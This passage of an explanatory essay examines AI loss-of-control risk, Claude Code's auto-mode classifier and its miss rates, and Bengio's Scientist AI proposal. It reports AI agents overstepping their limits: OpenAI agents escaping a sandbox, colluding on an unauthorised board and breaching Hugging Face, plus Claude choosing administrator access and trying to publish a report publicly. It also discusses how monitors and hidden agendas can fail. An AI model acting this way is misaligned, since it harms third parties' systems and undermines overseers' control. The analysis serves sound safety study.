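Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found in its own checks that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. However, customers may have reviewed some results later without Anthropic seeing it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests instead of real actions. Software engineering made up almost half of the calls, and programmers can often check an agent's work by running it. This kind of supervision may be harder in law or medicine.

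### Why users stopped approving each action

An agent that waits for permission is slower, and its user can't leave it unattended. According to Anthropic, the average Claude Code user now spends 20 hours a week with the tool. If it asked for permission a few times a minute, that user would have to make thousands of decisions a week.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they did push back when a decision seemed worth their attention. By June 2026, 62% had at some point bypassed the checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

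Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. To compare the classifier with people, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run an obviously dangerous command, which never ran.

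| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The table also shows that human review would have added little to the classifier. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with the 16 or so they would have caught if the two had failed independently. People were more likely to miss a command if the classifier had missed it too, so the two checks together would have blocked 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

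Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. The study also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, real developers would have to be several times more careful than the testers to close the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Anthropic's data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

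Competition adds to the pressure to reduce manual approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its own automated review and a full-access mode, so a competitor that insisted on manual approval would be selling a slower product. Anthropic reports that teams and businesses using auto mode finish about 25% more code changes, although more productive teams may have been more likely to adopt it.

Companies also compete on safety. Anthropic commissioned a test in which Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 succeeded with automated review and 137 succeeded when the model had full access. OpenAI has since updated its review system. Anthropic's classifier does worse against attacks aimed at the classifier. It initially missed 12% of the synthetic attacks that Apollo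 Research inserted into records of coding sessions, and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and small teams who hadn't chosen another setting. The usual way of running it no longer included a person approving each step. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

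### Models that reached systems they weren't authorised to use

In each step so far, a person decided what a model could do, even if only by clicking "don't ask again", but in July 2026 OpenAI's models gained access that nobody had decided to give them. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and had turned off the usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* describes how they escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

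OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to help investigate. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, to assess the models' behaviour. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a week after it ended.

METR's August report on the incident found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. If so, they were not hostile to Hugging Face, and the case fits the argument that an ordinary goal can be enough to bring a system into conflict with people. The case also makes Bengio and colleagues' worry about collusion look less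 speculative. However, these agents were copies of OpenAI's own models working on related tasks, and cooperation between different companies' systems may be much harder.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during security evaluations going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Staff had misconfigured the evaluations. Meta has disclosed a similar incident, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the cases that came to light after July.

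In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He used the phrase more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do in their argument. OpenAI lost control of what its agents did for some days, but after the breach it could still shut them down and pause its training runs.

Most of these models were taking part in hacking tests, some with their safeguards off, so the incidents are strong evidence that sandboxes can fail but weaker evidence about how often models exceed their permissions in ordinary work. Models do sometimes exceed them there too. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode stopped it. In another case, Claude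 failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. In both cases, Claude was trying to do the job, and its credentials or connections allowed more than the job needed.

### Affordances that nobody granted

A developer's list of a model's tools leaves out whatever the model can reach through software flaws and misconfigured systems. These weaknesses existed before the model did, but a more capable model can exploit more of them, which gives it more ways to act.

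Suppose a training environment has 50 connections to other services, and a model has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out through each. The model gets out about 5% of the time. A better model with a 5% chance per connection gets out 92% of the time with the same permissions. Cutting the connections from 50 to five would reduce this to about 23%.

A model's affordances can grow with its intelligence even when its permissions stay fixed. The 2026 incidents are evidence that intelligence and affordances depend on each other in practice, so multiplying separate probabilities for them would understate the risk.

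This inference has two limits. A model can only exploit flaws that exist, and defenders can use capable models to find and fix them first. The agents also had a task that gave them a reason to look for a way out, and a system without goals would have no such reason.

### Restrictions put back

In response to the July incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case, at what it called great cost and delay to its research.

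OpenAI cut the number of connections through which models in training might reach the internet, keeping some for logging, measurement and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found flaws in almost all of them. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured setting and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for the rest of the month.

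Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet. Models now practise on an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI's attacking agents found ways out of this environment as well, and an unintended way to communicate with each other. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws and added monitoring for models that try to collaborate. It will keep models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said how good the safeguards would have to be, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a decision to reconnect follows from better safeguards or from commercial pressure.

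Other organisations have tightened access too. Anthropic has begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards*, a November 2026 Reuters report published by Business Standard, describes several banks limiting how long their agents can run, which systems they can enter and which credentials they hold. The banks are also keeping passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach, so that agents can't edit the evidence of what they did.

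OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection. Sandboxes contain models during research, OpenAI tests their alignment and monitors them once staff start using them, and further safeguards apply when customers get access. According to eWeek, the extra monitoring requires about 20% more computing during development. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

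Over the same months, the agents that customers use gained more freedom. On 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced its offline training, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and team subscribers, not just in Claude Code. The difference in treatment makes some sense, since a released model has passed tests that a half-trained one hasn't, and a classifier checks its actions. But OpenAI's models are meant to power agents that browse the web and use apps for people. Offline training protects other people's systems only while it lasts. After release, the model will work on the live internet, where its developers have had less chance to see how it behaves.

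## Goals: what it is for a system to have one

An unguarded route to the internet matters much less if the system has no reason to use it. Whether it has one depends on its goals, which are hard to check for because researchers disagree about what a goal is. Bengio and colleagues define a goal as a preference that breaks a symmetry between outcomes. They call this preference arbitrary because the agent could have had the opposite one.

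### The symmetry test

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and when the game ends. A program could know them perfectly and have no reason to prefer checkmating its opponent to being checkmated. If its designers reversed the scores for winning and losing, the same program would use the same knowledge to lose. The designers therefore added its preference for winning to that knowledge.

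Swapping labels also works as a test for a classifier. Suppose engineers train a program on log likelihood to estimate the chance that a scan shows a tumour. If they exchanged the labels "tumour" and "healthy" throughout the data, they would get the same program with the labels exchanged, so the training favours neither. Now suppose they count every tumour case twice. If p is the true chance of a tumour and q is the estimate that minimises the training error, then

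q / (1 − q) = 2 × p / (1 − p).

The extra weight doubles the odds. If a scan has a 20% chance of showing a tumour (odds of 1 to 4), that chance is estimated at 33% (1 to 2). A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the estimate exceeds 25% would order one whenever the true chance exceeds about 14%.

Bengio and colleagues say that such a classifier has a preference, but it isn't clearly a preference about the world. The program favours one answer and, through the doctor, more biopsies. It doesn't favour people having tumours and can't affect whether they do. Anyone who knows about the weighting can undo it by halving the odds. The hospital could get the same biopsies from the unweighted program by lowering its threshold to 14%, which would put the preference in a written policy instead of a neural network. Scientist AI likewise reports probabilities and leaves people to decide what to do about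 them.

A language model trained only to predict human text passes the same test whether the text is kind or cruel. Instruction training then makes the model treat the two differently.

A symmetric training objective can still produce a system that acts as if it had goals. Suppose engineers train a network to predict a grandmaster's moves. The objective doesn't favour winning, and if the grandmaster had been trying to lose, the network would have learned to lose. But the grandmaster was trying to win, so a program that plays the network's top prediction will beat most people. Similarly, a model that continues a swindler's emails produces text that serves the swindler's goal of getting the reader's money. The predictor may have no goal while the writer it predicts has one, but this distinction offers little protection once a scaffold acts on the predictions.

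### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defined goals by their use in prediction. Someone could predict a chess computer's next move by working through its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and look for the best move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour, so they don't have to find the goal inside the machine. Assuming that an alarm clock wants to wake its owner doesn't help, because anyone who knows when it is set to ring can predict its behaviour just as well without that assumption.

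This account also allows as-if goals, such as those people attribute to evolution and markets. Its main difficulty is that any behaviour fits some goal. For example, a stone on the ground does what it would do if it wanted to lie there. To be informative, the account has to specify how much better a goal predicts the behaviour than a simpler explanation does.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid, sees cheese on the left or the right, and moves left or right. The measure is how much better the mouse's moves fit the hypothesis that it wants the cheese than the hypothesis that it moves at random.

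Since a mouse may want cheese and still make mistakes, the hypothesis includes a number β for how reliably it acts on its goal. If getting the cheese is worth +1 to the mouse and missing it −1, the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is

P = e<sup>β</sup> / (e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>).

When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and when β is large it almost always goes for the cheese. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses whichever β fits best:

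MEG = the average of log(predicted probability of the actual move) − log(1 / number of possible moves).

If a mouse goes for the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability of its moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing would give log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

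The score measures how strongly the behaviour supports the goal hypothesis over the random one. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, shows the typical odds after 20 separate trials if both hypotheses started out equally likely.

| Moves towards the cheese | MEG per trial | Goal-directed against random, after 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | About 1,000,000 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 47 to 1 |
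| 60% | 0.02 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0% | 0.69 | About 1,000,000 to 1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because consistently avoiding it is just as unlikely to happen by accident. This fits the symmetry idea that the opposite of a goal is also a goal.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for goal-directedness towards an outcome it can't affect. The tumour classifier therefore has no goal-directedness towards tumours, although it might have some towards biopsies. They also prove that if a system's actions today affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. Evaluators could therefore use a short test to look for signs of a long-term goal, although the test may not reveal what that goal is.

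Success at an easy task is weak evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues scored how strongly a player's behaviour in a small simulated grid indicated the goal of reaching a target. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, even a perfect player's score fell, because more ways of behaving would also have succeeded.

The score also depends on which outcomes the evaluator considers. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input can get the maximum score for "producing exactly this output", so scoring a language model on its own text reveals little. The score may be misleadingly low if the evaluator leaves out the outcome the system pursues. Goals that a system rarely pursues are also hard to detect. A mouse that went for the cheese in one trial in 10,000 and otherwise moved at random would score about 0.000000005. Even a million trials would provide practically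 no evidence of its goal unless the evaluator knew which trials to examine.

### Whether a measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They say a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and the person building the model has to make choices that the system's behaviour doesn't settle. For example, a mouse that goes for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and it might or might not still go for the cheese if it couldn't eat it until tomorrow.

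Another example is two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Its best move depends on the rival's strategy, which depends on its own, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

MacDermott and colleagues agree that their score depends on the choice of variables, so the disagreement is mostly about how much this matters. For loss of control, the exact description of a goal often makes little difference. A system that wants cheese and one that wants cheese with olives both fail if someone switches them off. The bluffing mouse is a more serious problem, because evaluators most need to detect AI systems that hide their goals.

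### How hard language models try

A mouse that wants cheese but can't smell it may wander as aimlessly as one that doesn't care. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

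In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five virtual blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked with an imprecise instrument. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. If random choices would give 15 cm on average, full use of its ability would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because 16 is halfway between 15 and 17.

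In tests of eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. When the models were ranked by how fully they used their abilities, the order stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

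These models are old by now, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were clearly persistent. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which could conflict with careful measurement. A model with a hidden goal might score low because it was pursuing something else, or high because it was trying to look cooperative. The score is therefore useful for tracking how persistently models pursue the tasks people give them, but it can't show that a model has no goals of its own.

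### Looking for a goal inside the network

Another approach defines a goal as an internal representation of an outcome that drives the system's choices. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such a representation in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose parameters anyone can download. They gave the model a text map of a small maze and had it move one step at a time towards a marked square. They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity.

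The probes placed the marked square within two steps of its true position on average, even in the largest mazes (15 by 15 squares), but recovered the walls less well. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 58% on average would have been correct in the reconstructed one. This suggests the model often made mistakes because it represented the maze incorrectly, although with only four possible moves, some mistakes would be correct in the reconstruction by chance. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstruction.

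These results show that the network represents where the marked square is, but a program that only drew maps would represent it too. To show that the representation works as a goal, researchers would have to change it and see the behaviour change. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the marked square, or the model's own position, was different. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. They conclude that the causal link between the representation and the moves remains unproven.

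The model also seemed drawn to useless keys, which nobody had told it to collect. When the maze contained one, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. Whether this counts as a second goal or just a habit depends on the definition of a goal, which is the kind of ambiguity Rajcic and Søgaard have in mind.

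### Whether a goal needs memory

A chess program that is given only the current position seems to be a counterexample to Bengio and colleagues' claim that a goal requires lasting memory, or a persistent state. It stores none of its earlier moves, yet it plays to win from any position because the board shows how far its attack has progressed. (The input also has to include the few facts about earlier moves that the rules depend on, such as whether castling is still allowed.) MacDermott and colleagues' method for calculating MEG also assumes that each decision depends only on the current state, and systems that work this way can still get the maximum score.

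The program's preference for winning persists in its parameters. If parameters count as a persistent state, the claim is true but doesn't distinguish Scientist AI from other systems, because Scientist AI's inference machine has parameters too. If only memory that changes during use counts, the claim is false.

Removing memory limits what a hidden goal could do. Suppose a hospital asks a memoryless system 1,000 questions, and its parameters contain a slight preference for one company's drug. All 1,000 answers could lean the same way, because the same parameters produce them. But if a doctor became suspicious on Tuesday, the system couldn't respond by behaving more carefully on Wednesday unless Wednesday's question hinted at the suspicion.

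Questions often contain such hints. A patient's record, for example, might include the system's earlier answers and the doctor's comments on them. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a hidden agent could try to work out its situation from the question. They suggest leaving out any mention of the AI or, where that isn't possible, stating that it is cut off from the world. This would be manageable for short, carefully written questions but much harder for questions that come with thousands of pages of documents.

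### Whether accuracy is a goal

Bengio argued in an online comment that an AI that only models the world, like a scientist who runs no experiments and just reasons about possible explanations, need not prefer any state of the world. He attributed such preferences to agency and rewards. Even so, it is easy to think of such an AI as having the goal of being accurate, and Bengio himself writes that the training "makes it want to model how the world works".

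A system can be shaped by an objective without wanting anything. A locksmith files a key until it fits a lock, so the lock determines the key's shape, but the key isn't trying to open anything. Similarly, training can adjust a forecasting program's parameters until they fit past data. If the program gives a 70% chance of rain, it doesn't prefer rain, and with the opposite evidence it would give a 70% chance of dry weather.

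Aiming for accuracy is a kind of preference, for right answers over wrong ones, but it needn't be a preference about the world. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows why. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If his basket doesn't match his list, he should change what is in the basket, but if the detective's notes don't match the basket, she should change the notes. Bengio's scientist is like the detective, because it becomes more accurate only by changing its answers.

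A system that wanted its forecasts to come true would be more like the shopper. If it gave a 70% chance of rain, it would have a reason to make rain more likely, perhaps by persuading someone to seed the clouds. A system that only reported probabilities would have no such reason.

How developers train a system partly determines which kind they get. Bengio and colleagues propose using a fixed dataset, so that training can reduce the error only by changing the system's parameters. A reinforcement learning agent, by contrast, earns its reward by changing its environment. Developers would lose the protection of a fixed dataset if they kept retraining a released forecaster on how its published forecasts turned out, as the bank-run example showed.

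This is a good reason to think that training on fixed data doesn't reward a system for influencing the world. But we can't infer from it what the trained network will do, because the network that learned the grandmaster's moves plays to win even though its training never rewarded winning.

### Which account the safety claim needs

The argument for Scientist AI relies on the claims that an AI system needs goals to escape human control and that developers can build a capable system without goals. Different accounts of what it is to have a goal support these claims to different degrees.

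The psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn to a magnet will press against a card in the way and never go around it, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another route. A system that escapes human control while people are trying to stop it has to behave more like Romeo. A chess program that prefers winning doesn't behave this way, because someone can always unplug it. So if loss of control requires a goal, having a goal must mean more than preferring an outcome. The system must also find new ways to reach that outcome when people block the old ones.

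Dennett's account best fits a system that keeps finding new routes to the same result, because attributing a goal to it is the simplest way to predict what it will do, whatever is going on inside it. On this account, a planned escape needs a goal almost by definition. But the account doesn't identify a part of the system that developers could remove to get rid of the goal. They would have to show that the system wouldn't keep finding new routes to that result in any situation it might meet, including those they hadn't tested.

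If a goal is an internal representation, developers have something specific to look for and might one day be able to delete it. But this definition also makes it less certain that loss of control requires goals, because a network might persistently pursue an outcome without representing it in any form researchers recognise.

If goal-directedness is a matter of degree, developers would need to know how much of it is dangerous. Neither MEG nor Everitt and colleagues' score specifies that threshold. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, a certificate that a system has no goals could cover only the goals somebody thought to test for.

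Developers can apply Bengio and colleagues' symmetry test to a training objective before they train anything. But to conclude that the resulting system is safe, they also need to show that a capable network trained on a symmetric objective won't act on a goal anyway.

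## Whether goals can be separated from capability

Scientist AI can only work if a system can be highly capable without having goals. There is a strong case that such a system is possible in principle, but the case that training can produce one is incomplete, since nobody knows how to do it. The case that it would remain without goals in deployment is weak, because it could gain them in use.

### Capable systems that pursue no outcome

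Google DeepMind's AlphaFold uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its shape, which can take months to determine in a laboratory. It is trained to predict the correct shape, whatever that is, and it does nothing to make a protein fold as predicted. Bengio and colleagues cite protein structure prediction as the best-known case of AI advancing science without being an agent.

AlphaFold makes only one kind of prediction, however. People chose the problem and collected the known structures it learned from, and they decide how to use its predictions.

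Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI can take over much more of this work without becoming a single agent. He describes advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a task, rather than as one mind with its own aims. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can keep growing until it covers nearly everything people want done. It can include agents, but progress doesn't depend on them. His example of a safe service is translation. A translator may need to know a lot about law and engineering to translate a contract for a dam, but it needn't care whether anyone builds the dam.

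The "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. People usually cite it to warn that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that it also allows a very intelligent system with a bounded goal, such as finishing one translation, and that not all goals give a system a reason to seek power. This separation is weaker than the one Bengio wants, because Drexler's services may have limited goals.

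Drexler also argued that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. The spread of coding agents since 2023 counts against this, since customers evidently like having one system do a whole job. Drexler accepted that AI services could help people with bad intentions or make dangerous agents easier to build, and wrote that researchers needed to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging.

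### Choosing experiments by information gain

A scientist also has to decide which experiment to run. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can do this without wanting any particular result, by estimating how much each experiment would reduce its uncertainty about which theory is true:

information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the result.

Suppose a farm's bees are dying, and the system thinks there is a 50% chance that the cause is pesticide, 25% that it is mites and 25% that it is a fungus. Its uncertainty is 1.5 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The table assumes that both laboratory tests are always right.

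| Experiment | What the system expects | Average uncertainty afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for pesticide | 50% chance of settling the question, otherwise mites and fungus are equally likely | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Test for mites | 25% chance of settling the question, otherwise pesticide is twice as likely as fungus | 0.69 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Count the dead bees again | The same result under every theory | 1.50 bits | 0 bits |

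The system recommends the pesticide test, and would do so whether the farmer hoped to find pesticide or feared it.

Because there are too many possible experiments to score individually, Bengio and colleagues would train a network to estimate how informative each one would be. For each training example, the system would pick an experiment and a theory, then simulate a result that the theory predicts. Another network would propose experiments, suggesting the more informative ones more often. The guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical proposals, and people would carry out the experiments. Screening is necessary because the most informative experiment can be harmful, such as spraying healthy hives with pesticide to see whether it kills the bees.

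A system could also gain information by tampering with the source, for example by hacking a laboratory's computers. Bengio and colleagues suggest excluding such actions from the experiments the system may consider.

The time over which the system adds up its gains also matters. Suppose an observatory learns 1 bit a night with its current telescope, but could spend one night installing a better one that yields 5 bits a night. Observing is the better choice for a single night, since installing the telescope yields nothing that night. Over ten nights, however, installing it first yields 45 bits instead of 10. A system that maximised information over years would therefore have a reason to acquire equipment, money and computing power, much like an agent with any other long-term goal. To avoid this, people would have to ask for one experiment at a time and decide what resources the research gets.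 The "pure scientist" in Bengio's online comment avoids the problem because it runs no experiments.

### Whether thinking needs a goal

Even a system that only reasons has to choose what to think about next. A mathematician looking for a proof tries one approach, notices that it isn't working and switches to another. This looks like pursuing a goal, and a system that never directed its own thinking would probably discover very little.

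The objection is right that discovery needs direction, but that direction can be limited to the search itself. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is an example. Bengio and colleagues note that the rules of Go fit on a page of code, while playing well takes a large network. The network learned from games that the program simulated using the rules, and its training rewarded winning. By their definition, it did have a goal, but the goal concerned only positions on a board. AlphaGo is therefore evidence that a system can become superhuman without goals about the wider world, but not that it can do so without any goals.

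*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, LawZero's mathematical paper of July 2026, allows directed thinking of this kind. A component may choose which database to search or which program to run, provided it judges searches by whether they reduce the predictor's error, not by their effects on the world. The predictor then uses the results to answer the current question. Developers must not train the predictor on the effects of its own searches, because that would bring back the pressure to steer the world.

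This limit is harder to maintain with more powerful tools. More computing power would reduce the error on almost any question, so a component that could rent servers would have a reason to rent as many as it could. Developers can prevent that with a fixed budget for each question, but the answers to hard questions would be worse.

### What capable agents have to know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that a system that keeps making good decisions when conditions change must have learned a causal model, which is an account of what causes what.

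Suppose a program diagnoses flu partly from fever, and then a drug that lowers fever becomes popular. The program should now give less weight to a normal temperature, because flu causes fever and the drug lowers the fever without curing the flu. A program that adjusted correctly to every change of this kind would have to encode the direction of cause and effect. If its decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, researchers can recover only an approximate causal model from them, and for small shortfalls the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

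In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for agents that carry out goals with many steps. If an agent achieves a wide enough range of such goals reliably enough, its choices reveal how likely each action is to have each result. Suppose a robot's gripper works 70% of the time, and researchers let the robot choose between gripping an object more than 50 times in 100 attempts and gripping it at most 50 times. A competent robot chooses the first goal. If the researchers raise the threshold from 50, the robot switches to the second goal at about 70, which reveals the gripper's success rate.

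If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ))).

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far its success rate may fall below the best possible. The table shows the largest error when P is 50%.

| Steps in the longest goals | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best possible | Agent at least 50% as successful |
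|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 points | 32 points |
| 101 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 1,001 | 2 points | 3 points |

Even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model of its environment if it can handle long enough goals. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need one. If one button lights a lamp 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, the first is the better choice, as it would be if the figures were 90% and 10%, so the agent's choice doesn't reveal the actual probabilities.

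The proof assumes that the world is finite, that its rules never change, and that the agent can observe it completely and get from any state to any other. Real life doesn't meet the last condition, because some accidents can't be undone. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect capable agents to have world models, but it doesn't prove that any actual AI system has one.

Both theorems show that competence at acting requires knowledge. This does not imply that a system with a world model must be an agent. A street map, for example, represents the streets a good taxi driver knows, but it is not an agent.

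Richens and Everitt also prove that, given an accurate causal model, one can work out the best decisions for any specified objective. This supports separating goals from capability. An engineer and a saboteur could use the same model of a river, one to prevent a flood and the other to cause one. The model doesn't determine which outcome to prefer, so the objective has to come from somewhere else. In the 2025 paper too, the agent receives its goal as an input.

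The best reason to think that separation is possible in principle is that a system can have all the information about how the world works without having any preference about what happens in it. Working out good plans from that information may still take great skill, as it does in Go even for someone who knows all the rules. The theorems don't establish whether a system can acquire that skill without practice in pursuing goals.

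The theorems undermine a different safety strategy, which is to keep an agent ignorant of how the world works. An agent needs that knowledge to pursue long-term goals competently in many situations, so limiting it would also limit the agent's competence.

### Predicting agents without imitating them

A system that predicts people well has to model their goals. If it can predict what a skilled swindler would write next, it seems to have nearly everything it needs to act as one.

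*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a design meant to keep the predictor from adopting the goals of the people it models. An ordinary language model trained on a company's brochure saying "this drug is safe" learns to continue the text as the company would. The Scientist AI would instead store the sentence as "the company's brochure said that this drug is safe" and treat the drug's safety as a separate question with its own probability.

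Suppose the system initially assigns a 50% probability to the drug being safe. Because the company wants to sell the drug, its brochure would call the drug safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. Reading the brochure therefore raises the probability only to 52%. Then an independent trial finds no serious side effects, which would happen 90% of the time with a safe drug and 10% of the time with an unsafe one. The probability rises to 91%. The system has used the company's motive to explain the brochure without acquiring that motive. It would likewise treat a sentence expressing a wish to survive as evidence about whoever wrote it.

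Outside science and mathematics, most data consist of people's claims, and the system rarely observes directly whether a claim is true. LawZero's researchers therefore require it to consider the truth of each claim as one possible explanation for why someone made it. They expect this to work because one fact can explain many people's claims more compactly than imitating each person can, but they present this as an assumption that needs testing. They specify what the labelling of text must achieve but do not give a finished method for it.

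Labelling text in this way changes the system's default output, but not what it can infer. An accurate predictor still gives a good answer if someone asks how a swindler would reply to a suspicious customer. Predicting people well therefore requires knowledge of how to act as an agent, and a goal-free predictor must have this knowledge without using it for a purpose of its own.

### The ten-bit argument

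Training might still give a system a hidden aim. For instance, some of the theories that Scientist AI uses to explain its data could fit the data but also contain instructions to mislead people. Bengio and colleagues reply that such instructions make a theory longer. Ten extra bits cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and they think an elaborate agenda would need many more. They add that the agenda would probably make the theory's predictions worse, and that plotting would use computing power the system needs for accurate answers.

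The penalty matters most when two theories fit the data equally well. Ten observations that are each twice as likely under the longer theory would cancel a ten-bit penalty. The penalty also applies to each agenda separately. Ten extra bits can be written in 1,024 ways. If one in 100 of those additions encoded a working agenda, about ten theories with agendas would together have about 1% of the honest theory's weight, compared with 0.1% for one alone. Agendas with different aims would partly cancel out when the system averages the theories' predictions, but agendas that shared an aim would not.

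Ten bits may also specify more than one would expect. A theory that explains human behaviour already has to describe agents, goals and deception. Adding one more agent could take few extra bits, because the theory can reuse that description.

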